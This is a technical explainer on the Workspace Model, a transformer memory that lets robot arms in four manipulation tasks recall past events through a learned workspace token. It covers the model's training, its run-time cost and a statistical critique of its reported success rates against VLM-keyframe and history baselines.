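S(t) = E(t) ∪ T(t)

In the example, the set at step 30 contains only the patch with the yellow block. At step 60 it contains the bowl as it looked at step 55 and the block as it looks now. At step 120 it contains two views of the bowl, from steps 55 and 115, and the current block. The set does not show where the first block lay before the robot picked it up, because that patch left the set as soon as the block moved.

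The two views of the bowl probably look almost the same, since the cubes inside can't be seen and the gripper hovers above in both. This doesn't affect the count, which depends only on the number of event patches. In DrawerRecall, by contrast, there is only one event, and its patch has to identify the correct drawer.

The memory includes transient patches because the policy no longer receives the camera image. If the token described only the past, the policy would have a record of the two cubes the robot had dropped but not the location of the third.

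### How much a person decides

The team chose the prompts and settings separately for each task. In the fourth task, HalfAndHalf, a real robot arm divides two or four cubes equally between two boxes that are too tall for the camera to see into.

| Task | Event that the question describes | Object at the event | Object in the present | Maximum events | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
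| CubeDrop | Gripper above the bowl | Bowl | Cube | 5 | 1 s |
| DrawerRecall | Other robot grasping the cube, with a drawer open | Drawer | Cube | 1 | 0.75 s |
| BalanceBar | Gripper lifting the bar from the middle | Bar | Bar | 1 | 0.8 s |
| HalfAndHalf | Gripper above a box | Gripper | Cubes | 4 | 1.5 s |

Each row reflects a person's understanding of how to solve the task. In BalanceBar, the first lift is informative because the bar tilts towards its heavier side. Whoever wrote the question to select exactly that lift already knew that the robot should learn from its first attempt. Choosing the object also takes some thought. In HalfAndHalf, pointing to the "brown box" could mark both boxes at every drop, whereas the gripper's location shows which box received the cube.

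The maximum number of events also contains information about the solution. CubeDrop's limit is five, the number of cubes the robot has to drop, and HalfAndHalf's is the largest number the robot has to place. These limits make sense if every demonstration is correct and the task never changes. They would be harder to set for a job like clearing a table, where the number of relevant events varies and nobody knows it in advance.

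The real-robot task needed further corrections by hand. Qwen3-VL sometimes detected an event within the first 30 time steps (0.6 seconds) of a recording, before the robot could have placed a cube, so the team deleted those detections for both the Workspace Model and the keyframe baseline. The team had also written a prompt, "black cubes", for tracking the cubes through the recording, but gave up on this and fixed the transient patches at the cubes' starting positions. This works in HalfAndHalf because the cubes start in a few known arrangements. However, the only test on real hardware therefore didn't show whether MolmoPoint can track moving objects well enough to train a robot's memory.

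The keyframe baseline depends at least as much on hand-set values. Its cooldown ranges from 30 steps in CubeDrop to 1,300 steps (65 seconds) in DrawerRecall, and in three of the four tasks the baseline ignores everything before a set time. The comparison is therefore between two methods that both need manual settings.

The main drawback of this approach is that it never labels an event that nobody asked about. If a cube rolled off the table in CubeDrop, or another robot took one out of the bowl, the answers to the question about the gripper would not show it. The person can add a question only after realising it is needed, and the team would then have to relabel the demonstrations and retrain both networks.

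Other recent robot memories share this dependence. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and stores the last frame of the important ones. For each task, an annotator studies representative demonstrations and writes the selection rules into a script, which then labels the remaining demonstrations. *MomentMem* (2026) trains a separate network to select keyframes from camera images, and notes that hand-set rules may need to change whenever the robot has to remember something different.

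*KEMO* (2026) describes a detector that doesn't need a person to supply a question about the task. It looks for peaks in a score computed from the robot's motion and keeps a candidate frame only if the scene has changed noticeably. This method should carry over more easily to new tasks, but events that don't involve the robot, such as the second robot closing the drawer in DrawerRecall, may not affect its motion.

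Another option is to let a VLM decide what matters. For its benchmark of whether robots can learn skills from videos of people, *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a description of the task and frames sampled twice a second. The prompt was "Identify the keyframes for this task." Sobol Mark and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a language model writes the event definitions for each new task. This seems feasible because their definitions and the prompts for Workspace Models are short.

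Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that a VLM may not know which parts of an image matter for controlling a robot. At present a person guards against this by naming the objects, such as the bowl, the bar or the drawer. If a VLM also chose the objects, a poor choice could go unnoticed until the trained robot failed. The team suggests using reinforcement learning to adjust what the robot remembers according to whether it completes its task.

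## How is the small model trained, and how does it run on the robot?

Once the salient sets are ready, Dashora and colleagues train two networks together. The encoder is the Workspace Model, which produces the workspace token. The decoder is trained to rebuild the salient set from that token alone, and its errors are the only signal that trains the encoder. In CubeDrop, if the decoder can recover every visit to the bowl from the token, the token must contain those visits, so a policy that receives it has the information it needs to stop after five cubes.

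### From camera images to one vector

The encoder is a transformer, a network that takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one using information from the others. Every time step adds three tokens to the sequence. The first represents the camera image. DINOv3 turns the image into patch vectors, and a pooling layer combines these into one. The second represents the robot's state, which a small network converts into a vector of the same length. The third is an input slot where the encoder puts its summary. It starts as random numbers that carry no information about the scene.

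The pooling layer works by attention, an operation that *Attention Is All You Need* made the basis of the transformer in 2017. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, explains it with three kinds of vector. A query represents the information sought, a key represents what an item has to offer, and a value holds the item's content. The better an item's key fits the query, the more its value counts in the result:

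score(i) = q · k(i) / √d

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σ exp(score(j))

result = Σ weight(i) · v(i)

Here q is the query, k(i) and v(i) are the key and value of item i, d is the length of the keys, and the sums run over all items. In the pooling layer, the items are the patches of one image, 49 of them in the simulated tasks. Training sets the query, which is then the same for every image. If one patch scores 5 and the other 48 score 0, that patch gets about 76 percent of the weight. The layer computes four such averages side by side, so it can pick out the cube and the gripper separately.

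Without pooling, each time step would add 51 tokens instead of three. *WorldToken* (2026), which compares robot policies that use 1, 4 or 50 tokens per observation, reports that the transformer that reads the history needs about 50 times as much computation for a single observation with 50 tokens as with one. The drawback of pooling is that averaging can obscure a small object before the encoder has compared it with anything from earlier steps.

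The transformer has two layers and vectors of 768 numbers for CubeDrop and HalfAndHalf, and three layers and vectors of 512 numbers for the other two tasks. By the usual count, it has between six and nine million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the eight billion in Qwen3-VL-8B. This count excludes DINOv3, which the team leaves unchanged.

In each layer, every token sends out its own query and draws on the other tokens. A causal mask blocks it from drawing on later time steps. The workspace token at step t is therefore

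w(t) = f(o(1), o(2), …, o(t))

where o(1) to o(t) are the observations so far and f is the encoder. Without the mask, the token for step 60 could contain a visit to the bowl that happens at step 115, which is information the robot won't have when it acts. The mask also makes training efficient. A 40-second CubeDrop demonstration enters the encoder as 2,400 tokens, and a single pass produces 800 workspace tokens, each with its own salient set to compare against.

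The labels do depend on later steps, though, because the labelling procedure places each event at the middle of a visit. At step 55, the encoder has no information that the gripper will leave the bowl ten steps later. It can only learn when in a visit the event usually falls.

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the team adds two codes to each one. A learned code marks whether the token is an image, a state or a slot, and a fixed pattern of sine waves marks the time step. The time code probably matters for counting, because an attention layer outputs an average, and the average of two identical vectors is the same as the average of five. If the visits to the bowl looked identical and had no time code, the encoder would have to infer their number indirectly, such as from their share of all the frames.

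### A decoder borrowed from object detection

The decoder has to output a set, which may contain one patch or eight, but most networks output a fixed number of values in a fixed order. Dashora and colleagues took their solution from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DETR, a system for finding the objects in a photograph. Earlier detectors typically proposed many boxes and then removed the near-duplicates with a hand-designed rule. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions at once, well above the number of objects in a typical photograph, and marks the surplus as "no object".

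The Workspace Model's decoder has eight slots. Each one outputs a reconstructed patch vector and a probability that the slot is in use. CubeDrop needs at most six slots, five for views of the bowl and one for the current cube, so at least two should stay empty. HalfAndHalf may need all eight, four for placements and four for the cubes' starting positions.

Each slot starts from its own learned query and attends to the workspace token. Because there is only one workspace token, it always gets the full attention weight, and all eight slots receive the same content from it. The slots can produce different patches only because their queries differ. Carion and colleagues point out that the queries in DETR must differ for the same reason.

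In CubeDrop, the workspace token compresses six patches of 768 numbers each, or 4,608 in total, into 768 numbers. It can't hold six arbitrary patches exactly, but five nearly identical views of a bowl contain far less information than five unrelated images would.

### Pairing slots with patches

The training procedure measures the decoder's error by comparing two sets, the decoder's outputs and the salient patches, so order shouldn't matter. Suppose for simplicity that each patch is a single number and the salient patches are 2 and 5. A decoder that outputs 5 and 2 has rebuilt the set perfectly, but comparing outputs with patches in order would give an error of 3 on each. The procedure therefore matches slots to patches before measuring the error.

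The pairing also has to be one to one. If each patch were paired with its closest slot, a decoder in CubeDrop could use a single slot for all five views of the bowl, which would keep the error small but lose the count.

For each possible pair, the procedure computes a matching cost:

c(i, j) = y(i) · ‖p(i) − p̂(j)‖² + λ₀ · CE(β(j), y(i))

In this formula, p(i) is patch i of the salient set, p̂(j) is the patch that slot j reconstructed, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between them. β(j) is the probability that slot j is in use. y(i) is 1 for a real patch and 0 for i = 0, which stands for leaving the slot empty. λ₀ is the weight of the second term. CE, the cross-entropy, is log(1/β) if y is 1 and log(1/(1 − β)) if y is 0, so it is large when β is far from y.

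Take three slots that predict 4.5, 2.2 and 3.0, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being in use. With λ₀ = 1, the costs are:

| Slot | Paired with 2 | Paired with 5 | Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 (4.5, probability 0.9) | 6.355 | 0.355 | 2.303 |
| Slot 2 (2.2, probability 0.8) | 0.263 | 8.063 | 1.609 |
| Slot 3 (3.0, probability 0.3) | 2.204 | 5.204 | 0.357 |

In the pairing with the lowest total, 0.975, patch 5 goes to slot 1, patch 2 goes to slot 2, and slot 3 stays empty. The next lowest total is 4.169, with patch 2 in slot 3 and slot 2 empty.

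There are only six pairings here, but eight slots and six patches allow 20,160. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all.

DETR ensures that every object gets a slot by padding the list of objects with "no object" entries until it is as long as the list of slots. Dashora and colleagues' written definition omits this requirement. Taken literally, it would allow the procedure to mark every slot empty whenever the patches were hard to rebuild, and the network could then learn to output nothing. The team follows DETR, so it presumably kept the requirement in the code.

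### What the training minimises

Once the pairing is fixed, two losses measure how far off the decoder is. The feature loss covers the content of the patches, and the activity loss covers which slots are in use:

L_feat = (1/|S|) · Σ y(σ(j)) · ‖p̂(j) − p(σ(j))‖²

L_active = (1/m) · Σ CE(β(j), y(σ(j)))

Both sums run over the slots j, and σ(j) is the patch paired with slot j, or 0 if the slot stays empty. The salient set has |S| patches, and there are m slots. In the example, the feature loss is (0.5² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.145, and the activity loss is (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.357)/3 = 0.228. With both weights set to 1, the total is 0.373.

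Training adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly to reduce this total. Slot 1's prediction moves from 4.5 towards 5 and slot 2's from 2.2 towards 2, while their probabilities rise and slot 3's probability falls. Slot 3's prediction of 3.0 doesn't affect the loss, because the slot should be empty. Training sums the losses over all time steps of a demonstration and recomputes the pairing at each network update.

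In CubeDrop, the number of slots in use should equal the number of visits so far, plus one if there is a cube on the table. The activity loss thus comes close to training the network to count, although the team never gives it a number. CubeDrop is also the only task in which the two losses have equal weight:

| Setting | CubeDrop | DrawerRecall | BalanceBar | HalfAndHalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
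| Length of the workspace token | 768 | 512 | 512 | 768 |
| Demonstrations | 272 | 272 | 272 | 300 |
| Batch size | 32 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Weight of the feature loss | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of the activity loss | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The need to count doesn't explain the larger weight, because HalfAndHalf also depends on how many cubes the robot has placed, and there the activity loss has a hundredth of the weight. The settings seem to come from trial and error on each task more than from a general rule.

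The remaining settings are much the same for all four tasks. The team uses AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate that rises to 0.0001 over the first few hundred updates (1,000 for the real robot) and then falls. During training, the team also randomly switches off a tenth of the networks' internal values, which makes the recordings harder to memorise. This seems sensible with so little data. If each item in a batch is a whole demonstration, the CubeDrop encoder goes through its training recordings more than 700 times.

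To guard further against memorising, Dashora and colleagues set aside a fifth of the demonstrations and keep the version of the network with the lowest error on them. An encoder could pass this check and still fail on the robot's own attempts. In Sobol Mark and colleagues' experiment with Fixed-Password, an encoder counted button presses well on unseen expert recordings but badly on the robot's attempts. Dashora and colleagues also trained the memory only once per task, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the random starting values.

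### Learning to move

Once the encoder is trained, the team freezes it and runs it over all the demonstrations, including those set aside earlier, to give every recorded time step a workspace token. The decoder is no longer needed after this, so the robot can run without it.

The team then trains a Diffusion Policy on the same demonstrations. Its loss is the squared error in the network's estimate of the added noise:

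L_action = ‖ε(k) − ε̂(A + ε(k), O, k)‖²

A is the recorded chunk, ε(k) is the noise at level k, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. O stands for the two most recent workspace tokens and the two most recent robot states, whereas in an ordinary Diffusion Policy it stands for the recent camera images and robot states. The policy uses O to compute a scale and a shift for the values in each of its layers. In CubeDrop, the two tokens together contain 1,536 numbers.

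The policy, which controls the robot's movements, trains for 500,000 updates with 128 examples each, compared with 5,000 updates for the CubeDrop memory encoder.

Despite Shipps's wording, the Workspace Model doesn't train the policy. It only supplies the input and stays fixed during this stage.

The separation also keeps the encoder's training from favouring the spurious cues that mislead policies trained directly on a long history, because the encoder never receives an action as a target. The policy in the second stage can still infer the last movement from the two robot states, but so can the two-frame baseline.

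However, the policy gets no camera image, so it depends on what the encoder stored. This could be a problem in CubeDrop, where the robot has to reach both a green button and a bowl. The prompts for this task name only the bowl and the yellow block. The button never appears in a salient set, and the bowl appears only from the first visit onwards. Most likely the button and bowl are in the same place in every attempt, so the policy can learn their positions from the recorded movements. If someone moved the button, the token might still reflect its new position, since the encoder receives the whole image and no loss penalizes it for storing more than it has to, but the training doesn't ensure this.

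Freezing the vision network also risks making the policy less reliable. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) normally trained the vision network together with the policy, but they also tested alternatives on a simulated task that requires high precision. With a small convolutional network, the policy succeeded in 94 percent of attempts when they trained everything from scratch, and in 58 percent when they froze a pretrained vision network. With a pretrained transformer, it succeeded in 70 percent of attempts when they froze the network and in 98 percent when they carefully trained it further. They concluded that the policy needs different visual features from those that popular pretraining methods provide.

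Dashora and colleagues freeze DINOv3 in the first stage and everything up to the workspace token in the second. The comparison isn't exact, because their pooling layer and encoder are trained on recordings of the task itself, and DINOv3 is a newer network that describes small regions of an image unusually well. Still, errors in the arm's movement never change how the system processes images. If the arm keeps closing its gripper slightly to the left of the cube, training can adjust only the policy.

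### One round of planning

The robot alternates between running the encoder and policy and moving the arm. For example, the CubeDrop arm might finish the last of eight planned actions at step 480, 24 seconds into its attempt.

1. The computer collects the eight observations from steps 473 to 480 and runs their images through DINOv3 in one batch.
2. The pooling layer and the state network turn them into eight image tokens and eight state tokens. With eight input slots, that makes 24 new tokens.
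3. The encoder processes the new tokens, drawing on what it has stored from the first 472 steps, and outputs eight workspace tokens.
4. The policy takes the last two workspace tokens and the last two robot states and turns random numbers into a chunk of sixteen actions.
5. The arm carries out the first eight actions, and the cycle starts again at step 488.

The encoder runs once per plan, while the policy's noise-removing network runs once for each of the 100 steps. For their real robots, Chi and colleagues trained the policy with 100 steps but ran it with only 10, which cut the time per plan to a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

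They also tested how many actions the arm should carry out before it plans again. Eight worked best on most of their tasks. With fewer, the arm's movements were less consistent from one plan to the next, and with many more it reacted too slowly to changes. Their policy performed just as well with delays of up to four time steps between the last image and the first action. Four steps would be 0.2 seconds at CubeDrop's rate.

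The actions are target positions rather than motor commands, and a faster control loop moves the arm towards each target. On the real robot, the recordings run at 50 steps a second, and each target consists of ten numbers: three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and one for the gripper. The six orientation numbers represent two directions that should be at right angles to each other. The network's predictions won't meet this condition exactly, so the software first corrects them. A controller running a thousand times a second then computes joint forces that pull the hand towards its target like a damped spring.

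### What a long history costs

The workspace token always has the same length, but the robot's whole memory grows with every step because the encoder computes each token from all the observations since the start of the attempt. The encoder keeps this full record, and the token gives the policy a short summary of it.

CubeDrop runs at 20 steps a second with three tokens a step, so one minute produces 3,600 tokens. In a full pass, the model compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Ten minutes produce 36,000 tokens, and a full pass over them takes 100 times as much attention work as a full pass over one minute. On the real robot, tokens accumulate two and a half times as fast if the encoder takes in every recorded step.

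*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that a self-attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent layer, which processes a sequence one step at a time, as long as the sequence has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. The CubeDrop encoder loses this advantage at 768 tokens, less than 13 seconds into an attempt.

A full pass for every plan would also repeat nearly all of the earlier computation. Key-value caching avoids this by storing each token's key and value in each layer, so at the next plan the encoder computes them only for the 24 new tokens. *CSR* (2026), which applies the technique to language models that control robots, explains that the stored vectors remain valid because later tokens can't alter earlier ones under causal attention. The mask that hides later tokens during training therefore also makes caching possible. Over a one-minute attempt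 with 150 plans, caching cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 50.

The cache increases memory use, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) identifies as the technique's drawback. The increase is small here because the encoder is small. In CubeDrop, the cache stores 3,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 22 megabytes after one minute and about 220 after ten.

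With a cache, the attention work for each new plan grows in proportion to the length of the history, not to its square. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (2021) draws the same distinction between a single query and a full pass. After ten minutes, the CubeDrop encoder would need roughly 5 billion arithmetic operations per plan for attention. *WorldToken* reports 19 billion for the image network alone to process one observation. For a robot that works for ten minutes at a time, processing the current observation would probably still take more computation than attending to the history.

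Attention work grows with the square of a demonstration's length. This is most a problem in training, because the encoder has to process each demonstration in full, repeatedly. A ten-minute demonstration would need 225 times the attention work of a 40-second one. Methods such as the one in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* reduce the computer memory a full pass uses, but not the number of comparisons.

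Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder can become cumbersome with very long sequences. Besides caching, which they already use, they propose two changes to the network. One is a block-diagonal attention mask, which divides the history into blocks and lets tokens attend only to others in the same block. This limits the computation, but it also limits how far back the memory reaches. With 20-second blocks, a CubeDrop arm would start the second block with no record of the cubes it dropped in the first, unless the count were somehow passed between blocks.

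A sliding window softens the boundary without removing it. *FlashNeRD* (2026), which describes a network that predicts how robots move, limits each layer to a fixed number of recent frames, so the cost per step doesn't grow. Stacked layers reach further back than a single one, because each can draw on what the layer below has gathered. The total reach in frames is

R = 1 + Σ (S(l) − 1)

where S(l) is the number of frames that layer l can draw on. Two layers with a window of 200 steps each would reach back 399 steps, or about 20 seconds. That is half a CubeDrop attempt.

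*FlashNeRD* gives another reason for the limit. If a cache grows beyond the lengths used in training, the network attends over time spans it hasn't learned to handle, and its predictions can change. The Workspace Model has no such limit, so if the arm misses several grasps and takes twice as long as any demonstration, the encoder receives both unfamiliar images and time codes that were not in its training data.

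The other proposal is to make the encoder recurrent, so that it computes each workspace token from the previous one and the current observation:

w(t) = f(w(t−1), o(t))

The record behind the token would then disappear, and every step would take the same amount of computation. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) compares the storage used by a very small transformer and a very small recurrent network. After 1,024 steps, the transformer's history takes up 262 kilobytes, while the recurrent network's state still takes up 128 bytes. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) tests a recurrent memory on π0.5, a large robot model that takes 91 milliseconds per plan without the memory. The memory adds about 36 milliseconds at the longest history tested, where full attention would have to process about 4,000 tokens.

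Recurrent networks are harder to train, however, because they must process a demonstration one step at a time, while the present encoder processes all 800 steps at once, and because the training signal can fade as it passes back through hundreds of steps. They also can't recover information they failed to store. If a recurrent encoder misses the visit to the bowl at step 55, every later token will have the wrong count. The present encoder still has the tokens from step 55 in its cache and can use them again at step 120.

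## How well and how fast did it work?

Dashora and colleagues tested the Workspace Model on four tasks that a robot can't solve reliably from its current camera image. It had the highest success rate in all four, and it planned about four times as fast as a policy that queries a vision-language model (VLM) during the task. Its lead in simulation is too large to be luck, but the evidence from the real robot is much more limited.

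### The four tasks

All four tasks use a Franka Research 3, a research robot arm. Three of them run only in a simulator, ManiSkill3.

CubeDrop, the task with the vanishing cubes, tests counting. The arm also has to locate each new cube when it appears, because the spot is random.

DrawerRecall tests whether a robot can remember a location. A second robot shuts a block in one of three drawers, so a robot with no memory would open the right drawer about a third of the time.

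BalanceBar tests whether a robot can use what it learns during an attempt. A long bar has its centre of mass, the point where it balances, in one of three places. In the demonstrations, the arm first lifts the bar by the middle, which makes it tilt. It then lifts the bar at the centre of mass, so that it stays level, and only this second lift counts.

Dashora and colleagues call this in-context adaptation, since the robot changes its behaviour within an attempt while its networks stay fixed. The adaptation is modest, because the demonstrations show the correct second grasp for all three positions. The robot only needs to recognise which tilt it saw and repeat the matching grasp, without working out anything new about balance.

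In HalfAndHalf, the real arm has to divide two or four cubes, each 4 centimetres wide, equally between the two tall boxes. A person steered the arm through 75 demonstrations for each of four starting arrangements, placing the cubes in a set pattern. The last cube is difficult because the table can look the same whether the robot began with two cubes or four, but the cube belongs in a different box in each case.

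All 20 trials of HalfAndHalf began from the same arrangement, with two cubes in the middle column, so the last cube always belonged in the same box. A policy that always chose that box would pass without remembering anything, and only trials with four cubes would reveal this. Nothing suggests that the Workspace Model succeeded this way. The two-frame baseline learned from the same demonstrations and chose the wrong box about half the time, so the demonstrations don't seem biased towards either box. Still, the real-robot result only covers dividing two cubes.

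| Task | What the robot has to remember | Demonstrations | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CubeDrop | How many cubes it has dropped, from 0 to 5 | 272 | 100 |
| DrawerRecall | Which of 3 drawers holds the block | 272 | 100 |
| BalanceBar | Which of 3 places the bar balances at | 272 | 100 |
| HalfAndHalf | Whether it started with 2 or 4 cubes | 300 | 20 |

The robot never has to tell more than six situations apart, and in three of the tasks it only has to distinguish two or three. A workspace token with several hundred numbers can store far more than that. The tasks therefore test whether the memory keeps the right information for long enough, but not how much it can hold.

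### The baselines

The team compared the Workspace Model with three Diffusion Policies that receive camera images directly: a two-frame baseline, a keyframe baseline and a strided-history baseline. For the keyframe baseline, a VLM selects past images while the robot acts. The strided-history baseline receives past images taken at regular intervals, going back far enough to cover what the task requires.

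Dashora and colleagues say they tuned the baselines separately for each task to make them as strong as possible, and kept the Workspace Model's settings very similar across tasks. The second claim is a little overstated, because the weight of one of the model's two losses is a hundred times larger in CubeDrop than in the other tasks.

The keyframe baseline takes its idea from BPP, a method by Sobol Mark and colleagues, but it is a different system. It queries Qwen3-VL-8B about one image, whereas BPP queries the much larger Gemini 3 Pro about two. Its policy uses a convolutional network instead of BPP's transformer. Dashora and colleagues also don't describe anything like BPP's practice of withholding recent keyframes during training.

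The baseline and the Workspace Model's labels both use Qwen3-VL-8B, so neither method benefits from a better VLM. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it also means that beating this baseline isn't the same as beating BPP itself.

The length of the action chunk may also have held the baselines back. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that plain history worked better with chunks of 50 actions than with chunks of 10. The two-frame baseline and the Workspace Model's policy predict 16. The paper gives no separate figure for the other two baselines, but if they also predict 16, a longer chunk might have helped them.

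The other choice is the vision network. The Workspace Model processes images with DINOv3, whereas the two-frame and strided-history baselines use a basic convolutional network, so the results don't separate the benefit of the memory from the benefit of DINOv3. Testing a Diffusion Policy that received DINOv3's output without a workspace token would have helped to separate them. The result of that test is hard to predict, because Chi and colleagues found in 2023 that freezing a pretrained vision network, as the Workspace Model does, made a Diffusion Policy less successful.

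On the real robot, the baselines with longer histories (strided-history and keyframe) couldn't pick up the cubes reliably using only the fixed camera that overlooks the table. The team also trained versions of them with an additional camera on the robot's wrist. This improved their results somewhat, but the Workspace Model still did better with the fixed camera alone.

The baselines leave out two of the main alternatives: robots that keep their memory as written text, and robots that run on large vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are VLMs adapted to output movements. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. One model updates a written summary and issues short instructions, which a VLA carries out. Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with systems of this type.

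### Success rates

The Workspace Model succeeded in 91.5 percent of trials, averaged over the four tasks. The keyframe baseline came next with 66.8 percent. A robot with perfect hand control but no memory would average about 31 percent if it guessed: 8 percent in CubeDrop, a third in DrawerRecall and BalanceBar, and half in HalfAndHalf. The keyframe baseline scored far above that, so its memory must have worked at least part of the time.

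In simulation, the Workspace Model scored 92 percent in CubeDrop, 100 percent in DrawerRecall and 89 percent in BalanceBar. Its average across these three tasks and the real robot was 91.5 percent, so its score on the real robot must have been 85 percent (4 × 91.5 − 281), or 17 successes in 20 trials.

This calculation assumes that the simulated scores, which come from a comparison of training targets in the paper's appendix, are from the same trials as the average. They probably are, because the remainder is a multiple of 5 percent, as any score from 20 trials must be. Scores from different trials would usually have left a remainder that isn't a multiple of 5 percent.

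Seventeen out of 20 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express how much a success rate could be off, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies the formula to methods that generate and train robot policies, with ten independent runs per method and task. The range can be wide: 9 successful runs out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. For the Workspace Model on the real robot, p is 0.85 and n is 20, and the interval runs from about 64 to 95 percent. The same formula gives much narrower ranges for the simulated tasks:

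| Task | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CubeDrop | 92 of 100 | 85–96% |
| DrawerRecall | 100 of 100 | 96–100% |
| BalanceBar | 89 of 100 | 81–94% |
| HalfAndHalf (calculated) | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |

### Could the lead be luck?

Dashora and colleagues give the two averages as 91.5 ± 2.2 and 66.8 ± 3.2 without defining the margins. The first margin matches one standard error, which measures how much an average would typically vary if the team repeated the trials:

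SE = ¼ · √(Σ p(1 − p)/n)

Summing over the four tasks with the Workspace Model's scores gives 2.2 percentage points. HalfAndHalf's 20 real trials account for almost four-fifths of the variance, because that task counts as much towards the average as tasks with five times as many trials.

A 95 percent interval is about twice as wide as a margin of one standard error. It runs from roughly 87 to 96 percent for the Workspace Model and from 61 to 73 percent for the keyframe baseline. The Workspace Model leads by 24.7 points, with an interval from about 17 to 32, and luck in the trials can't explain a gap that large.

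The average is less informative about the real robot than about simulation. If the keyframe baseline's margin was calculated with the same formula, an average of 66.8 with a standard error of 3.2 means it succeeded in 7 to 15 of its 20 real trials. Its average in simulation would then be between 64 and 77 percent, well below the Workspace Model's 94. But on the real robot, the Workspace Model's lead could be anywhere from two to ten successes. A lead of ten would be convincing, but two equally good policies could easily finish two successes apart.

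The real-robot comparison with the two-frame baseline, which succeeded about half the time, is somewhat clearer. If both policies were equally good, a difference as large as 17 successes against 10 would occur in about 4 percent of such experiments.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), at the usual standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, distinguishing a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy, and distinguishing 75 percent from 85 percent takes about 250. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites an example in which two policies differ by 18 points after 20 trials each, yet there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is the better one.

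The team ran 100 trials per task in simulation, which is a reasonable standard. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a set of simulated robot tests, recommends at least that many for conclusions about a single task. Running 100 trials narrows the confidence interval to about 10 percentage points either side for a policy that succeeds half the time, and about 6 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Doing the same on a real arm takes much more work, because someone normally has to put the cubes back after each trial.

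Trials on real hardware may also be less informative than the same number of independent trials. The formulas treat each trial as independent, but *Physical AI* points out that trials can share a set-up, an operator or a long continuous session. For example, if the lighting happened to suit one policy on the afternoon of its tests, it would have suited that policy in all 20 trials.

### One training run per task

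The intervals above only cover chance in the trials, such as where a cube appears. Training also involves chance, because a network starts from random values and receives its examples in random order. A number called a seed determines these random choices. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot policies encode actions, distinguishes the seeds used to set up the trials from those used to train the policy.

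Dashora and colleagues trained the memory with a single seed per task, so all 100 CubeDrop trials test the same encoder. If one seed in three produced an encoder that sometimes missed a visit to the bowl, the team could still have drawn a good seed and reported 92 percent. Another thousand trials with that encoder would not have revealed the problem, but training the memory and the policy again from several seeds would have. Most of the extra computing would have gone into the policies, since the CubeDrop encoder needs only 5,000 updates.

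This matters more for the exact percentages than for the comparison with the keyframe baseline. Training luck could explain the Workspace Model's 25-point lead over four tasks only if it had favoured that model repeatedly. It could more easily explain differences of a few points, such as the one between CubeDrop and BalanceBar.

The choice of tasks adds another uncertainty. *Memory Without Curation* reports success rates with a similar allowance for the number of trials, and cautions that this allowance doesn't reflect variation across tasks. Here, the team that developed the method also chose the tasks, and tested everything with one type of arm. Each task has a few moments worth remembering, which someone can describe in a one-line question to a VLM. The method was designed for such tasks, and it may do worse where the important moments are harder to define.

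Each task also had its own Workspace Model and policy, so no trained network had to handle both cubes and drawers, or work out from an instruction which events mattered for the task. The researchers suggest combining workspace tokens with general-purpose policies that handle many tasks, but they haven't tested this. They also report no trials under changed conditions, such as a fourth drawer or a bar with a different balance point.

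### Planning time

Dashora and colleagues compared the methods' speed by measuring the average time each took to process the observations from the last action chunk and plan the next one. At 20 actions a second, one control step lasts 50 milliseconds.

| Method | Time per plan (ms) | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two-frame baseline | 41.3 | 0.8 |
| Strided-history baseline | 41.3 | 0.8 |
| Workspace Model, batching and caching | 49.2 | 1.0 |
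| Workspace Model, batching only | 52.9 | 1.1 |
| Workspace Model, neither | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| Keyframe baseline, batching | 199.5 | 4.0 |
| Keyframe baseline, no batching | 302 | 6.0 |

Most of the Workspace Model's speed comes from batching, or processing the images from one chunk together instead of one at a time. Batching saves 42 milliseconds, while caching, which reuses earlier computations, saves less than 4. Caching should matter more in longer attempts, where there is more to reuse.

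At its fastest, the Workspace Model takes 8 milliseconds longer per plan than the two-frame baseline. The strided-history baseline is as fast as the two-frame one, so the Workspace Model is no faster than policies that simply receive more images, though it succeeds more often. It is faster than methods that query a VLM while the robot acts.

How much the difference matters depends on what the arm does during planning. In CubeDrop, the arm carries out eight actions per plan, which takes 400 milliseconds. If it stands still while it plans, it spends about 11 percent of its time waiting with the Workspace Model and a third with the batched keyframe baseline. Such waiting would slow down an assembly line but would hardly affect whether a cube lands in a bowl.

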